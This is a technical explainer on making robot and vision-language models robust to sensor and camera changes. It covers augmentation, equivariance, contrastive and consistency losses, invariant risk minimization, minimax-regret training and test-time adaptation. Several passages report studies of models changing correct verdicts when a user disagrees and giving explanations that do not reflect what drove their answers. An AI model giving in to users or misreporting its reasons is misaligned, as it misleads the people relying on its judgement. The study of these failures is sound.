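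These findings are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues. If typed words generally influence a model more than pictures do, a typed sign of danger will trigger refusal more reliably, and a typed excuse will override a correct judgement more often. The company should test the robot with messages that conflict with the camera. If the dispatcher writes that the yard is clear while a worker is in view, the robot should still wait.

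Some changes of verdict may be reasonable. The misleading arguments include invented legal or historical background, and real background of that kind can properly change a moral judgement. Similarly, if someone tells the robot that the figure in the aisle is a test dummy, the right response depends on whether the robot can rely on the message. A tester should therefore include true messages as well as false ones, because otherwise a robot that ignores all messages will get a perfect score.

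*MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found the same reliance on text in newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each image was paired with several possible actions. People rated how acceptable each action was and reported whether they had relied on the text, the image or both. When people's average ratings of two actions for the same image differed by at least one point out of five, the models ranked the two actions in the same order as people did only 53 to 62 per cent of the time. A single human rater agreed with the other two 72 per cent of the time.

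Where people had relied at least partly on the image, an automated judge found that 54 to 79 per cent of the models' explanations rested on the text alone or on no real evidence. These figures are approximate because the judge agreed with human annotators on 71.5 per cent of a sample.

When the researchers also greyed out the image in cases where the explanation had seemed to depend on it, the rating often stayed the same. Removing the text in text-based cases changed the rating more often. A robot's statement that it slowed down because of a worker is therefore weak evidence of the actual cause.

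### Model size

In Moral Dilemma Simulation, Qwen3-VL-32B was more consistent between text and images than the smaller 8B version. In Liu and colleagues' larger comparison, the effect of model size depended on the kind of pressure. The table gives the share of verdicts on personal moral topics that changed for the smallest and largest models they tested in each of three families.

| Family and size | User disagrees | Symbol in image |
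|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B to 32B | 71% to 89% | 25% to 6% |
| Gemma 3, 4B to 27B | 80% to 91% | 13% to 7% |
| InternVL3, 2B to 38B | 52% to 14% | 19% to 7% |

In all three families, the largest model was less affected by symbols than the smallest, but in two of them it gave in to the user more often. Liu and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions better may also be more likely to go along with the user. InternVL3 shows that a larger model doesn't have to give in more often. Newer versions weren't consistently steadier than older ones.

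On Xiao and colleagues' test of harmless text paired with harmless pictures, Qwen3-VL-32B gave unsafe answers more often than the 8B version, at 54.5 per cent compared with 46.7. The larger Gemma 3 model did better than the smaller one, with 59.9 per cent unsafe answers at 27B and 68.9 at 12B. These models are all fairly small, so the results are a poor basis for predicting how the largest ones behave. A company that replaces its robot's model with a larger one should repeat the tests on priorities as well as those on recognition.

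### A diagnostic procedure

The procedure below assumes that the robot behaves correctly with the colour camera and wrongly with the thermal one. As in the earlier example of the worker in the aisle, the robot waits if p × w is greater than D, where p is its probability that a person is in the way, w is the penalty it assigns to an injury, and D is the penalty for delay. The tester can't observe w directly, but can raise D in simulation until the robot stops waiting. At that switching point, D*, p × w equals D*, so w = D*/p.

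1. Confirm, as in a recognition test, that the thermal image contains the information the robot needs. If it doesn't, the sensor is at fault and the remaining steps don't apply.
2. Record p for the worker and for things that might be confused with a worker, such as a heating pipe or an empty vest. If p is low for the worker and stays low for the other things, the failure is missed recognition. If p is high for one of the other things, the reference has shifted.
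3. If p is correct, remove the worker from the scene and compare the robot's behaviour. If it acts the same with and without the worker at every value of D, the goal was not triggered.
4. If the worker's presence does affect the robot, find D* with each camera and calculate w. A different w means that the weighting has changed.

With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Input | p for worker | p for pipe | D* | w = D*/p | Diagnosis |
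|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.5 | 0.01 | 500 | 1,000 | Correct behaviour |
| Thermal | 0.05 | 0.01 | 50 | 1,000 | Missed recognition |
| Thermal | 0.05 | 0.5 | 50 | 1,000 | Shifted reference |
| Thermal | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | Goal not triggered |
| Thermal | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 | 100 | Changed weighting |

In three of the faulty cases, the robot switches at a delay penalty of 50, so it behaves the same way towards the worker in all three. These cases differ only in their values of p.

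The value of p must be the one the robot uses when it acts. Asking a vision-language model whether a person is present may itself draw the model's attention to the person, so the tester should ask in a separate run. If the robot gives no verbal answers, a probe or a sparse autoencoder feature can stand in for p, provided that changing it also changes the robot's behaviour.

A robot can have several of these faults at once. If the thermal camera lowers p to 0.05 and the robot also assigns an injury a penalty of only 100, D* falls to 5. Correcting recognition alone would raise D* to 50, and the robot would still drive on when the delay penalty was 120. The tester should therefore rerun the whole procedure after each repair.

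## Training a concept to hold across inputs

Once tests show that the fault is in recognition, the company can retrain the robot so that its concept of a person works with the new camera as well as the old one. One training method, augmentation, requires only that the engineer can list some changes to a picture that don't affect the right answer. Another, invariant risk minimization, requires the much stronger assumption that misleading cues vary in reliability from one training site to another while the real ones don't.

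### Varied data and augmentation

The most direct method is to train on pictures from every camera, position and kind of weather the robot will meet. Augmentation is a cheaper version, in which software alters the pictures the company already has, for example by turning, cropping or darkening them, and keeps the labels. Training then minimises the average of

loss(c(f(T(x))), y)

where x is a picture, y is its label and T is a randomly chosen alteration.

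*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes augmentation as "feature removal". If the colour of every vest varies at random during training, the network has to find people by something other than orange. But recolouring the whole picture also removes the red of the "fragile" label. The engineer therefore has to choose alterations separately for each goal concept and check that none of them changes C(s).

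Since colour pictures don't record temperature, the robot also needs real thermal images. Similarly, CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, recognises objects in drawings and other renditions as well as in photographs, largely because its training data included renditions too. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained a version of CLIP only on natural images, taken from a set of 57 million, and this version did significantly worse on renditions.

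Randomly chosen training alterations can also leave out the ones that matter. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the robot model π0 under 17 disturbances, including noisy pictures, reworded instructions and errors in the arm's movements. The model succeeded in 62.6 per cent of simulated tasks on average. After extra training on randomly chosen input disturbances, the average was 61.8 per cent. Success with dead pixels rose from 20.8 to 54.5 per cent, but success with ambiguous or distracting instructions fell from 79.2 to 56.7 per cent.

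Guo and colleagues' method mostly picks the disturbance that currently raises the model's error the most, but still tries the others occasionally. It also trains the model on small errors in the movements. Success averaged 76.6 per cent with the full method and 69.3 per cent without the rule for picking disturbances, so the rule accounts for about half of the improvement. The gain was much smaller, from 37.1 to 40.8 per cent, when an external force pushed the arm, a disturbance that the training didn't include.

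### Architectures with built-in symmetry

An engineer can build the effect of an alteration into a network's structure instead of showing the network many altered pictures. A function f is invariant under a change T if T leaves its output the same, so that f(T(x)) = f(x). It is equivariant if T changes its output in a known way, T′, so that f(T(x)) = T′(f(x)). For example, if a worker moves ten pixels to the left in the picture, an equivariant map of people's locations shifts to the left too.

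Convolution, a basic operation in many image networks, is equivariant to shifts because it applies the same small filter at every position. Take a one-row picture with brightness values 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0, and a filter that subtracts each value from the next. The output is 0, 5, −5, 0, 0. If the bright spot moves one place to the right, the output becomes 0, 0, 5, −5, 0, the same pattern shifted one place. The largest output is 5 in both cases, so a readout that takes the maximum is invariant. The robot needs invariance to recognize that a person is present regardless of position, and equivariance to steer, since steering depends on where the person is.

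Designers can handle rotations similarly, by applying several rotated copies of each filter, and can extend the idea to three-dimensional lidar scans. The network then needs no training examples of the rotated scenes. This works only if the new input can be calculated from the old one. That isn't possible when the camera moves from the mast to the bumper, because the move reveals surfaces that the old picture didn't show, or when the input switches to thermal images.

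Invariance can also remove information the robot needs. An image of a standing worker, rotated by 90 degrees, looks much like an image of a worker lying down. A network that ignores each figure's orientation will detect both workers, but its output won't show which one is lying down and may be injured. An equivariant network preserves the orientation, so a later readout can use it.

Another way to handle a moved camera is to convert the picture into a list of objects with positions in space. Moving the camera then just rotates and shifts those positions. *ProGAL-VLA* (Darabi and Trivedi, 2026) describes a robot model built this way. A ready-made detector finds the objects, and a second module places them in three dimensions and remembers those temporarily out of sight. A planner turns the instruction into a short sub-goal, such as "grasp green mug", which the system must match to an object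 before the arm moves.

The model succeeded in 71.5 per cent of LIBERO-Plus tasks in which the robot's starting position had changed, compared with 30.3 per cent for the earlier model with the best overall score. Under camera changes, it succeeded in 93.2 per cent of tasks, compared with 92.8 per cent for the earlier model. Under image noise it did worse than the earlier model, with 74.8 per cent compared with 89.3. Reasoning about objects in three dimensions therefore helped most when the arm started in an unfamiliar position, and hardly at all when the camera changed. Darabi and Trivedi trained the model on LIBERO-Plus data and tested it only in simulation.

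### Contrastive training on paired inputs

Contrastive training doesn't require that anyone can calculate one input from the other. It needs only matched pairs, which the company can record by mounting both cameras on one robot. The network turns colour picture i into a list of numbers uᵢ and thermal picture j into vⱼ. It then has to pick out the thermal partner of each colour picture from a batch:

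Lᵢ = −log [exp(sim(uᵢ, vᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(uᵢ, vⱼ)/τ)]

Here sim measures how similar two lists are, and a smaller τ makes differences in similarity count for more. Suppose τ is 0.1 and a colour picture has similarity 0.8 to its partner and 0.5 and 0.3 to two wrong thermal pictures. The fraction is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. If the partner instead scores 0.5 and the wrong pictures score 0.8 and 0.3, the fraction falls to 0.05 and the loss rises to 3.1. Without the wrong pictures, the network could make every pair match by giving all pictures the same representation.

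The network learns only the distinctions that help it find the partner. If each batch contains a worker, a crate and an empty yard, it never has to distinguish a worker in a freezer suit from a wrapped carton. The engineer should therefore include difficult alternatives, such as the same corner of the yard with and without the worker. The basic loss also pushes apart two different scenes that both contain workers. A supervised version avoids this by treating scenes with the same label as matches.

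The loss does not reward the network for keeping information that only one camera records, such as the "fragile" label. SimMMDG splits the representation into a part that the inputs share, which it trains contrastively, and a separate part for each input. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared it with ordinary training in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* SimMMDG was right 63.4 per cent of the time at recognising actions from video and sound in an unfamiliar kitchen, and ordinary training 59.8 per cent. At judging the sentiment of recorded speech, SimMMDG was right 64.7 per cent of the time and ordinary training 65.6 per cent.

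SimMMDG combines several techniques, so these figures don't isolate the effect of contrastive training. Darabi and Trivedi tested that effect by training their model with and without a contrastive loss that linked sub-goals to objects. The model picked the right object out of eight 71 per cent of the time with the loss and 57 per cent without it. Contrastive training still doesn't guarantee one shared direction per concept. Lee and colleagues found that in CLIP, which is trained contrastively, the directions for the same object in images and in text lay far apart.

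### Consistency losses across views

A consistency loss can constrain a robot's behaviour instead of its internal representation. In August 2026, *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* applied one to the robot model π0.5. The researchers rendered the same simulator state from the usual camera and from a moved one, then trained the model to produce the same demonstrated movement from both images.

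π0.5 produces a movement by starting from random numbers and correcting them in steps. The loss for each pair is

L = average squared error of the two predicted corrections + λ × (difference between them)²

Training on pairs already penalises disagreement to some extent. Suppose the right correction is 1.0 and the two predictions are 0.8 and 1.4. The squared errors are 0.04 and 0.16, which average 0.10. Of this, 0.01 comes from the mean prediction being 1.1 instead of 1.0, and 0.09 comes from each prediction being 0.3 away from that mean. The consistency term only gives the second part more weight, about 2.8 times as much in this experiment. It contains no information about the right correction, so it adds no penalty when both views give the same wrong prediction.

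The table shows success rates in per cent. The researchers blacked out the wrist camera throughout, so that the model couldn't rely on a view that stayed the same.

| Training | Usual camera | Moved camera |
|---|---|---|
| Usual camera only | 91.1 | 16.8 |
| Varied cameras, unpaired | 78.7 | 74.7 |
| Matched pairs | 93.6 | 79.8 |
| Matched pairs and consistency loss | 94.2 | 87.2 |
| Consistency loss applied to mismatched scenes | 50.8 | 25.8 |

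Matched pairs alone provided 63 of the 70 points gained with the moved camera, and the consistency loss added the other 7. The last row shows that the pairs must match, so a company can't pair a colour recording from one shift with a thermal recording from another and require the same movement for both.

On a real robot arm, the team trained with three synchronised cameras and tested from three new camera positions. Adding the consistency loss raised successes from the new positions from 48 to 67 out of 90, and from 5 to 14 out of 30 in the hardest task, taking headphones off a stand. From the three familiar positions, the two methods succeeded 80 and 79 times out of 90. The remaining failures with the headphones mostly happened near the moment of contact, where the new views hid the thin headband or made small angle errors likely.

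The team also trained with pairs from a limited range of positions and tested on views outside that range. The loss improved results at unfamiliar distances and horizontal angles, but it made results worse when the pairs covered an 8-degree change in elevation and the test used 15 degrees. Moving the delivery robot's camera from the mast to the bumper mainly changes its height, so the company should record pairs at bumper height.

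Before settling on this loss, the researchers tried giving the model extra internal features that stay the same across views. Such features help only if the robot's behaviour depends on them. In one attempt, the success rate with a moved camera was only 15.3 per cent, apparently because the model could bypass the stable features and keep using the ordinary ones.

### Invariant risk minimization

The methods so far depend on someone knowing which changes matter. If nobody has noticed that the robot relies on orange vests, nobody will recolour them. Invariant risk minimization tries to find such cues automatically. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, divide the training data into environments, such as different sites, and look for a representation on which one readout is the best possible in every environment:

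minimise Σₑ Rₑ(c∘f), where c must also minimise Rₑ(c∘f) in each environment e

Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, f is the encoder and c is the readout. This is hard to solve directly, so in practice they minimise

Σₑ [Rₑ(f) + λ (dRₑ(w·f)/dw)²], with the derivative taken at w = 1

The number w multiplies the network's output. If a slightly larger or smaller w would reduce the loss in some environment, the output is underconfident or overconfident there, and the second term adds a penalty.

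The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits. They gave digits from 0 to 4 one label and digits from 5 to 9 another, and switched a quarter of the labels at random, so shape predicts the label 75 per cent of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green.

| Cue | Training 1 | Training 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |

Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimization, pools the two training environments. Colour predicts the correct label 85 per cent of the time in the pooled data, so a network that minimises its average error learns to rely on colour and fails when the relationship between colour and label reverses.

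A network that uses only colour, with 85 per cent confidence, is too confident in the first environment and not confident enough in the second. With the usual logarithmic loss, the derivative is a(0.85 − p), where a = ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 and p is how often colour is right. This gives +0.087 in the first environment and −0.087 in the second, and the penalty is the sum of their squares, 0.015. A network that uses only shape, with 75 per cent confidence, has a derivative of zero in both environments, so its penalty is zero.

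The colour network still has the lower ordinary loss over the two environments, 0.845 compared with 1.125. The method therefore selects the shape network only if 0.015λ is more than the difference of about 0.28, which requires λ to be above about 19. With a smaller λ, it selects the colour network, just as ordinary training does.

In the experiment, ordinary training scored 87.4 per cent on the training environments and 17.1 per cent on the test environment. Invariant risk minimization scored 70.8 and 66.9 per cent. Ordinary training on grey digits scored 73.5 and 73.0 per cent, so an engineer who knows that colour is misleading does better to remove it than to use invariant risk minimization, which is meant for cases where nobody knows which feature is misleading.

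### Why the method often fails

Engineers normally choose λ by holding back some training data and keeping the setting that scores best on it. Here that method selects the wrong network, because colour is right more often than shape in both training environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found this effect when they used each of the three digit environments in turn as the test. Invariant risk minimization averaged 51.8 per cent accuracy and ordinary training 52.0 when they chose settings on the training environments, compared with 70.2 and 58.5 when they chose settings on the test environment. The objective can work, but tuning it requires data resembling the test environment.

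Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied a model in which some features have a fixed relationship to the label and others have one that varies between environments. They proved that if everything is linear, invariant risk minimization finds the right predictor, which uses only the fixed features, when there are more training environments than varying features. Otherwise, its solution relies on varying features, and a predictor that uses only those can even have a lower training loss than the right one.

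Each extra environment rules out some false solutions, but cues that each vary between environments can still look stable in combination. Suppose vests predict workers 80 per cent of the time at one site and 90 at another, while yellow floor markings predict them 90 per cent of the time at the first site and 80 at the second. A mixture of the two cues may then look equally reliable at both sites. The digits are an easy case because they have only one varying feature and two environments. A real yard may have dozens of varying features, such as clothing, background temperature and time of day.

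Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that a non-linear network can almost satisfy the practical objective and behave properly on nearly all the training data, yet act like an ordinary network on test data that differ enough from the training data. If the misleading relationship reverses, the network's accuracy can fall to almost zero. Their proofs assume bell-shaped distributions and unlimited data, and don't establish how often this failure happens. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also found failures of the practical penalty in variations of the digit test, most clearly when colour was the stable cue and shape was not.

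### Domain generalization in 2025 and 2026

Invariant risk minimization is a method for domain generalization, in which researchers train models on several environments and test them on one the models have seen no data from. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare eight specialised methods with ordinary training on seven collections of images. When ordinary training also used augmentation and a large enough network, none of the eight methods beat its average score by more than one point.

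Later work largely supports this finding. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) describes ordinary training as "hard to beat" and cites similar results on WILDS, another benchmark. Combining several models seems more promising, since *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) notes that such ensembles often bring substantial improvements. According to *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey of methods that label every pixel, researchers used to extract general features from a small labelled collection, but now they start from a broadly trained model and try to preserve what it has learned while adapting it.

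Dong and colleagues carried out a similar comparison in May 2026 for models with several kinds of input, using 7,402 networks. They describe the gains from specialised methods as marginal, but the gains varied by task. The best method beat ordinary training by about one point on sentiment and by eight on diagnosing motor faults from sound and vibration, where it scored 78.2 per cent. A model trained on the test conditions themselves scored 99.9 per cent on the motor task, so most of the loss remained. MBCD was the best method for recognising kitchen actions from video and sound but came last on the motor task, so the company can't choose a method from a general ranking.

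Extra inputs didn't always help either. On a collection of actions by people, animals and cartoon figures, ordinary training scored 68.9 per cent with video and sound, and 67.9 per cent when the researchers added a record of movement in the image. All the methods were considerably less accurate when an input was corrupted or missing, so a robot trained with both cameras also needs practice with each one alone.

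### Seeking out the situations where goals come apart

In the maze experiments with colour and shape, no training situation separated the two properties. Even if a few situations separate the intended goal from a substitute, ordinary training may give them too little weight. Suppose the robot avoids orange vests instead of people, and that one training scene in 1,000 contains a worker without a vest. If a safe delivery earns 1 and an injury earns 0, the robot's average reward is at most 0.001 below the best possible. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best average could still produce this robot.

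Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose training on the situations where the agent has most to gain. Regret is the difference between the best achievable reward in a situation and the reward the agent gets. With π as the agent's policy, θ as the situation and V as the expected reward, the objective is

min over π of max over θ of [V*(θ) − V(π, θ)]

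where V*(θ) is the best achievable reward. In the example, a second program would select the scene with no vest, where the regret is 1, and keep selecting scenes like it until the robot protected the worker. Regret works better here than low reward. If a scene is impossible for any robot, its reward is always low and training on it is useless, but its regret is zero.

They proved that a policy within ε of the best possible on this objective also earns an average reward within ε of the best possible after deployment, whatever the mix of situations, as long as training could have generated those situations. The proof assumes that the policy can observe the whole situation. If it can't, as with a robot that has a limited camera, no policy can avoid some regret, and the guarantee is weaker by that amount.

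In their experiments, a simulated mouse searched mazes for cheese that was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, it went to the corner instead of the cheese unless about 10 per cent of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods learned the right goal when the share was only 1 per cent. The strongest one, which edited mazes and used the exact regret, did well in all three tasks even when only one maze in 100,000 distinguished the right goal from the wrong one.

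A real system has to estimate the regret, for instance by using the highest reward the agent has earned in a maze. In a task with keys and chests, the agent seldom earned a high reward by chance, so these estimates were too low in the mazes that mattered, and the maze-editing method did worse than ordinary training. The method also needs a simulator that can produce workers without vests, and a reward that is correct in those cases. Someone still has to define the concept before the method can search for its neglected cases.

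### When invariance goes too far

Invariance is useful only for changes that leave the right answer the same. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that ordinary image classifiers reacted to irrelevant changes but also failed to react to relevant ones. For almost any image in two standard collections, they could alter the content that determined its class without changing the network's internal activity. They name the standard classification loss as one cause. A network can minimise this loss by encoding only enough evidence to get the label right, so if colour is enough, also encoding shape reduces the loss very little.

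Training for robustness can make this worse. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen et al., 2019), classifiers trained to ignore small changes to their input were more likely than normally trained ones to keep the same answer when the right answer had changed. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr et al., 2020) describes a trade-off between this error and the opposite one, changing the answer when the right answer has stayed the same. Suppose an engineer trains the delivery robot so that changes of up to 2 degrees at any pixel don't affect its answer. If a worker's freezer suit is only 1 degree warmer than the wall, the picture with the worker differs from the picture of the empty wall by less than 2 degrees at every pixel, so the robot has to give the same answer to both.

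Requiring consistency across views has the same danger. Suppose a pot has a crack on its left side. The left camera shows the crack, but the right camera's picture is identical to that of an intact pot. If the network must give the same answer for both views of a pot, its two answers for the cracked pot must match, and so must its two answers for the intact pot. The right-hand pictures are identical, so all four answers must be the same. The network can satisfy the rule only by ignoring the crack, even when the left camera shows it clearly.

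A weaker penalty causes part of the same damage. Suppose one pot in five has such a crack, and training minimises the squared error of each view's answer plus λ times the squared difference between the views. The best answer for a visible crack is then

(1 + 0.2λ) / (1 + λ)

The network gives a visible crack a probability of 1 when λ = 0, 0.6 when λ = 1 and 0.36 when λ = 4. If the robot reports damage only when the probability is above 0.5, the penalty at λ = 4 stops it from reporting a crack in plain view. From the right-hand side, the best answer is 0.2 for all three values of λ, which is the share of cracked pots.

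A better requirement is that the network's answer from each view should be the probability of damage given what that view shows. The network will then give the same answer from every view that carries enough information, and an appropriately uncertain answer from the others. For the pot, that means 1 or 0 from the left and 0.2 from the right. Ordinary training already favours these answers if the labels are attached to the pot rather than the picture. If the engineer adds a consistency loss, it should either apply only to pairs where both views show the relevant evidence, or move only the less informative view's answer towards the other.

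The robot also has to act sensibly when its answer is uncertain, for instance by looking at the other side of the pot. ProGAL-VLA measures uncertainty as the entropy of its attention over objects, H = −Σ αᵢ ln αᵢ, where αᵢ is object i's share. With two blocks, H is about 0.10 when the instruction fits one of them (shares of 0.98 and 0.02) and 0.69 when it fits both equally well, which triggers a request for clarification. ProGAL-VLA requested clarification in 81 per cent of ambiguous cases, compared with 9 per cent for OpenVLA. On clear instructions, it succeeded 89 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for OpenVLA.

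### Which method suits which shift

| Shift or fault | Method to try first | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, noise, poor light, small knocks | Augmentation that favours the most harmful changes | Software that can imitate the changes |
| Rotated or shifted lidar scan | Equivariant network | A new scan that can be calculated from the old one |
| Camera moved | Matched views, then a consistency loss | Synchronised cameras or a simulator, covering the new height |
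| Colour camera replaced by thermal | Labelled thermal images, then contrastive training | Recordings from both cameras on one robot |
| Known misleading cue, such as vests | Recoloured or staged examples without the cue | Someone who has noticed the cue |
| Unknown misleading cue | Varied sites, with invariant risk minimization as an experiment | Many sites, and one kept aside for tuning |
| Rare scenes that separate the goal from a substitute | Minimax-regret training | A simulator that can produce them, and a correct reward |

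If the robot recognises the worker but its goal doesn't respond, the repair should target a later stage of processing, as with MMAligner. If the company can't retrain at all, it can try to adapt the existing network to the new camera.

For the delivery robot, the company should start by collecting data, because in the camera experiment matched pairs improved results far more than the added loss did. It could record from both cameras at bumper height on cold nights and summer afternoons, and stage scenes with workers who are lying down or not wearing vests. It should keep one site out of training and choose every setting by the results there, scoring the difficult groups separately. A consistency loss is worth adding only if it improves those scores without making the robot miss workers who appear in only one camera's images.

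## Changing sensors after deployment and noticing when a concept is lost

Training can prepare a robot only for the sensor changes its builders expect. Later, a camera may break or its supplier may stop making it, and the company then has to get the robot working again with few recordings from the new sensor and often no labels. The company can convert the new signal into the old format, recalibrate the software on recordings from both sensors, or let the model adjust itself to the new data. It also needs a way to detect, while the robot is working, when the robot's concept of a person no longer picks out people.

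### Converting the new signal into the old format

*AnyCamVLA* (Heo, Woo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the robot's policy unchanged and alters only its input. A second network takes the images from the moved camera, along with the positions and lens settings of the old and new cameras, and generates the picture the old camera would have taken. The policy then acts on that picture. The second network has 171 million parameters, compared with 3.3 billion for the robot model π0.5, and runs fast enough to keep up with the policy.

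The table shows success rates in per cent on simulated tasks after the team moved the outside camera by up to 15 cm and 60 degrees.

| Method | Small move | Medium move | Large move |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 unchanged | 92.4 | 72.2 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 retrained on varied views | 87.6 | 87.9 | 86.2 |
| π0.5 with converted images | 96.4 | 94.8 | 92.5 |

Retraining also made the policy worse from its original viewpoint. Retraining on only one of ten long tasks lowered success from new viewpoints on the other nine. Conversion avoids this forgetting because it leaves the policy's parameters unchanged.

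Using a poor converter can be worse than using none. On the long tasks, π0.5 succeeded 49.0 per cent of the time without conversion and 31.7 per cent with a simple method that treats the scene as a flat surface. With the network, its success rate was 33.2 per cent before the team trained the network on simulated images and 88.6 per cent afterwards. On a real arm, the network kept success close to the level of the original viewpoint without extra training, although one of the two cameras stayed in place.

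Moving the delivery robot's camera from the mast to the bumper shifts it 2.5 m, far more than in these tests. Heo and colleagues warn that their method can fail when the two viewpoints are far apart or objects hide much of the scene. From the bumper, a crate hides ground that the mast camera could see. The converter has to fill in the hidden area with something plausible, and bare ground is usually more plausible than a worker lying there. The policy could then receive a sharp picture of an empty yard when a worker is behind the crate. The converter should mark every area the new camera can't see, and the braking rule should treat those areas as unknown.

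Converting one touch sensor's signals into another's can reduce accuracy. In *Cross-Sensor Touch Generation*, Rodriguez, Dou and colleagues (2025) had a robot press two sensors against the same spots and trained a converter on the paired signals. One sensor, Soft Bubble, covers about 16 times the area of the other, GelSlim. Software located a held object with an average error of 0.22 mm using real Soft Bubble signals, 0.92 mm using signals the converter produced from GelSlim, and 3.23 mm using signals from a conversion method that needed no matched pairs. Converting from the small sensor to the large one was harder than the reverse because the converter had to generate signals for the area beyond the small sensor's edge.

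Another option is to convert each sensor's signal into a physical quantity. *Code as Tactile Supervisor* (2026) describes a program that monitors a robot's grip by measuring how far an object presses into the sensor's surface. For a new sensor, engineers replace only the adapter that estimates this depth from raw readings. In simulation, the average depth at which an object began to slip differed by less than 0.05 mm between sensors, and the program recovered from every overload. Similarly, a braking rule based on a worker's distance in metres could still work after a camera change if the new adapter estimates the distance correctly.

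### Recalibrating on recordings from both sensors

Even a replacement sensor of the same type can give different readings. In *DexSkin*, Wistreich, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a soft touch-sensitive skin for robot fingers and trained a policy to turn a pen upright in the gripper, and to do it again after someone knocked the pen back. To calibrate replacement sensors, they placed them in a chamber, raised the air pressure steadily and fitted a curve to the readings from each sensing point. They used the curves to convert each new reading into the one the old sensor would have given at the same pressure.

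| Sensors | Turned pen upright | Recovered after the knock |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Replaced, not calibrated | 13 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Replaced and calibrated | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

A separate policy that had trained without touch turned the pen upright 19 times out of 20 but never recovered after the knock. The first stage is therefore a poor test of whether the touch sensor works, and a company should judge a replacement sensor by the parts of the task that need touch. The uncalibrated policy also did worse at the first stage than the policy without touch, so misleading touch readings can hurt performance more than having no touch sensor at all.

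The chamber works because it applies a known pressure. For a thermal camera, the company could use a plate at a known temperature, as it would use a marker to correct a misaligned camera. But such corrections can't turn a colour detector into a thermal one, because a pixel's colour doesn't determine the temperature of the object it shows.

In *AnyThermal*, Maheshwari, Karhade and colleagues (2026) trained a thermal encoder on unlabelled pairs of colour and thermal images of the same scenes. They started with two copies of the image network DINOv2. One copy stayed fixed and received the colour images. The other received the thermal images, and contrastive training pulled its summary of each one towards the fixed copy's summary of the matching colour image.

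They then used thermal images to search a database of colour images for one from the same place. On urban drives, the best match was correct 27.2 per cent of the time with the original DINOv2 and 75.4 per cent with the thermal encoder. In a second test, which labelled each region of a thermal image, the thermal encoder raised the average overlap with the correct regions from 45.5 to 53.5 per cent. This test used a new readout trained on labelled thermal images, so it doesn't show that a readout built for colour images would still work.

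The variety of the colour-thermal image pairs mattered more than their number. An encoder trained only on aerial recordings did worse on urban scenes than DINOv2 with no thermal training. The team also left out a large off-road collection because many of its colour images had poor visibility, making them weak examples for the thermal encoder to match.

The delivery company has the same difficulty, since it wants the thermal camera for night, when the colour camera works least well. It could record paired images at dusk or under temporary lights. The thermal encoder will also copy any mistakes the colour encoder makes, such as representing a worker on the ground as cargo, so the company still needs some staged scenes with known labels.

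### Letting the model update itself

Test-time adaptation updates a model on the new data as they arrive, without labels or matched pairs. In an early version, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, change less than 1 per cent of the network's parameters. For each batch of images, the method measures the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each internal channel and replaces each value x with

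γ(x − μ)/σ + β

It then adjusts γ and β to lower the entropy of the network's answers. ProGAL-VLA uses the same measure of uncertainty to decide when to ask for clarification. With two possible answers, entropy is 0.67 if the network gives one of them a probability of 60 per cent and 0.33 if it gives one 90 per cent. Wang and colleagues chose entropy because confident answers are more often correct.

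On photographs with added noise, blur and weather effects, the error rate was 44.0 per cent with Tent and 49.9 per cent with the rescaling step alone. But when a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographs of house numbers, Tent raised the error rate from 71.3 to 79.8 per cent.

*ZeroSiam* (2025) points out that lowering entropy strengthens the network's top answer whether or not it is right. If the robot gives a worker a 40 per cent probability of being a person, the update tends to push that probability towards zero. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, show how this can remove a concept. They took a network trained on tissue images from one hospital and adapted it to images from two others. They also adapted a network trained on ordinary photographs to foggy ones.

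| Change of input | Answer | True share | Predicted before updating | Predicted after updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 2 to hospital 4 | Tumour | 50.2% | 37.2% | 47.6% |
| Hospital 2 to hospital 5 | Tumour | 50.4% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Clear photographs to heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

At hospital 5, differences in the images had already put more than half of the tumour images on the "normal" side of the network's fixed boundary. The updates made the network more confident about these images and moved similar ones to the same side, so each update started from a more skewed position than the last. Eventually, the network classified every image as normal. It would still score well on entropy, because the updates lower entropy.

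Nielen and colleagues reduce this risk by giving each predicted class equal weight in the updates, which prevented collapse in their tests. However, the method sorts images into classes using the network's own predictions. If the network already labels heating pipes as "person", the pipes receive the weight intended for people.

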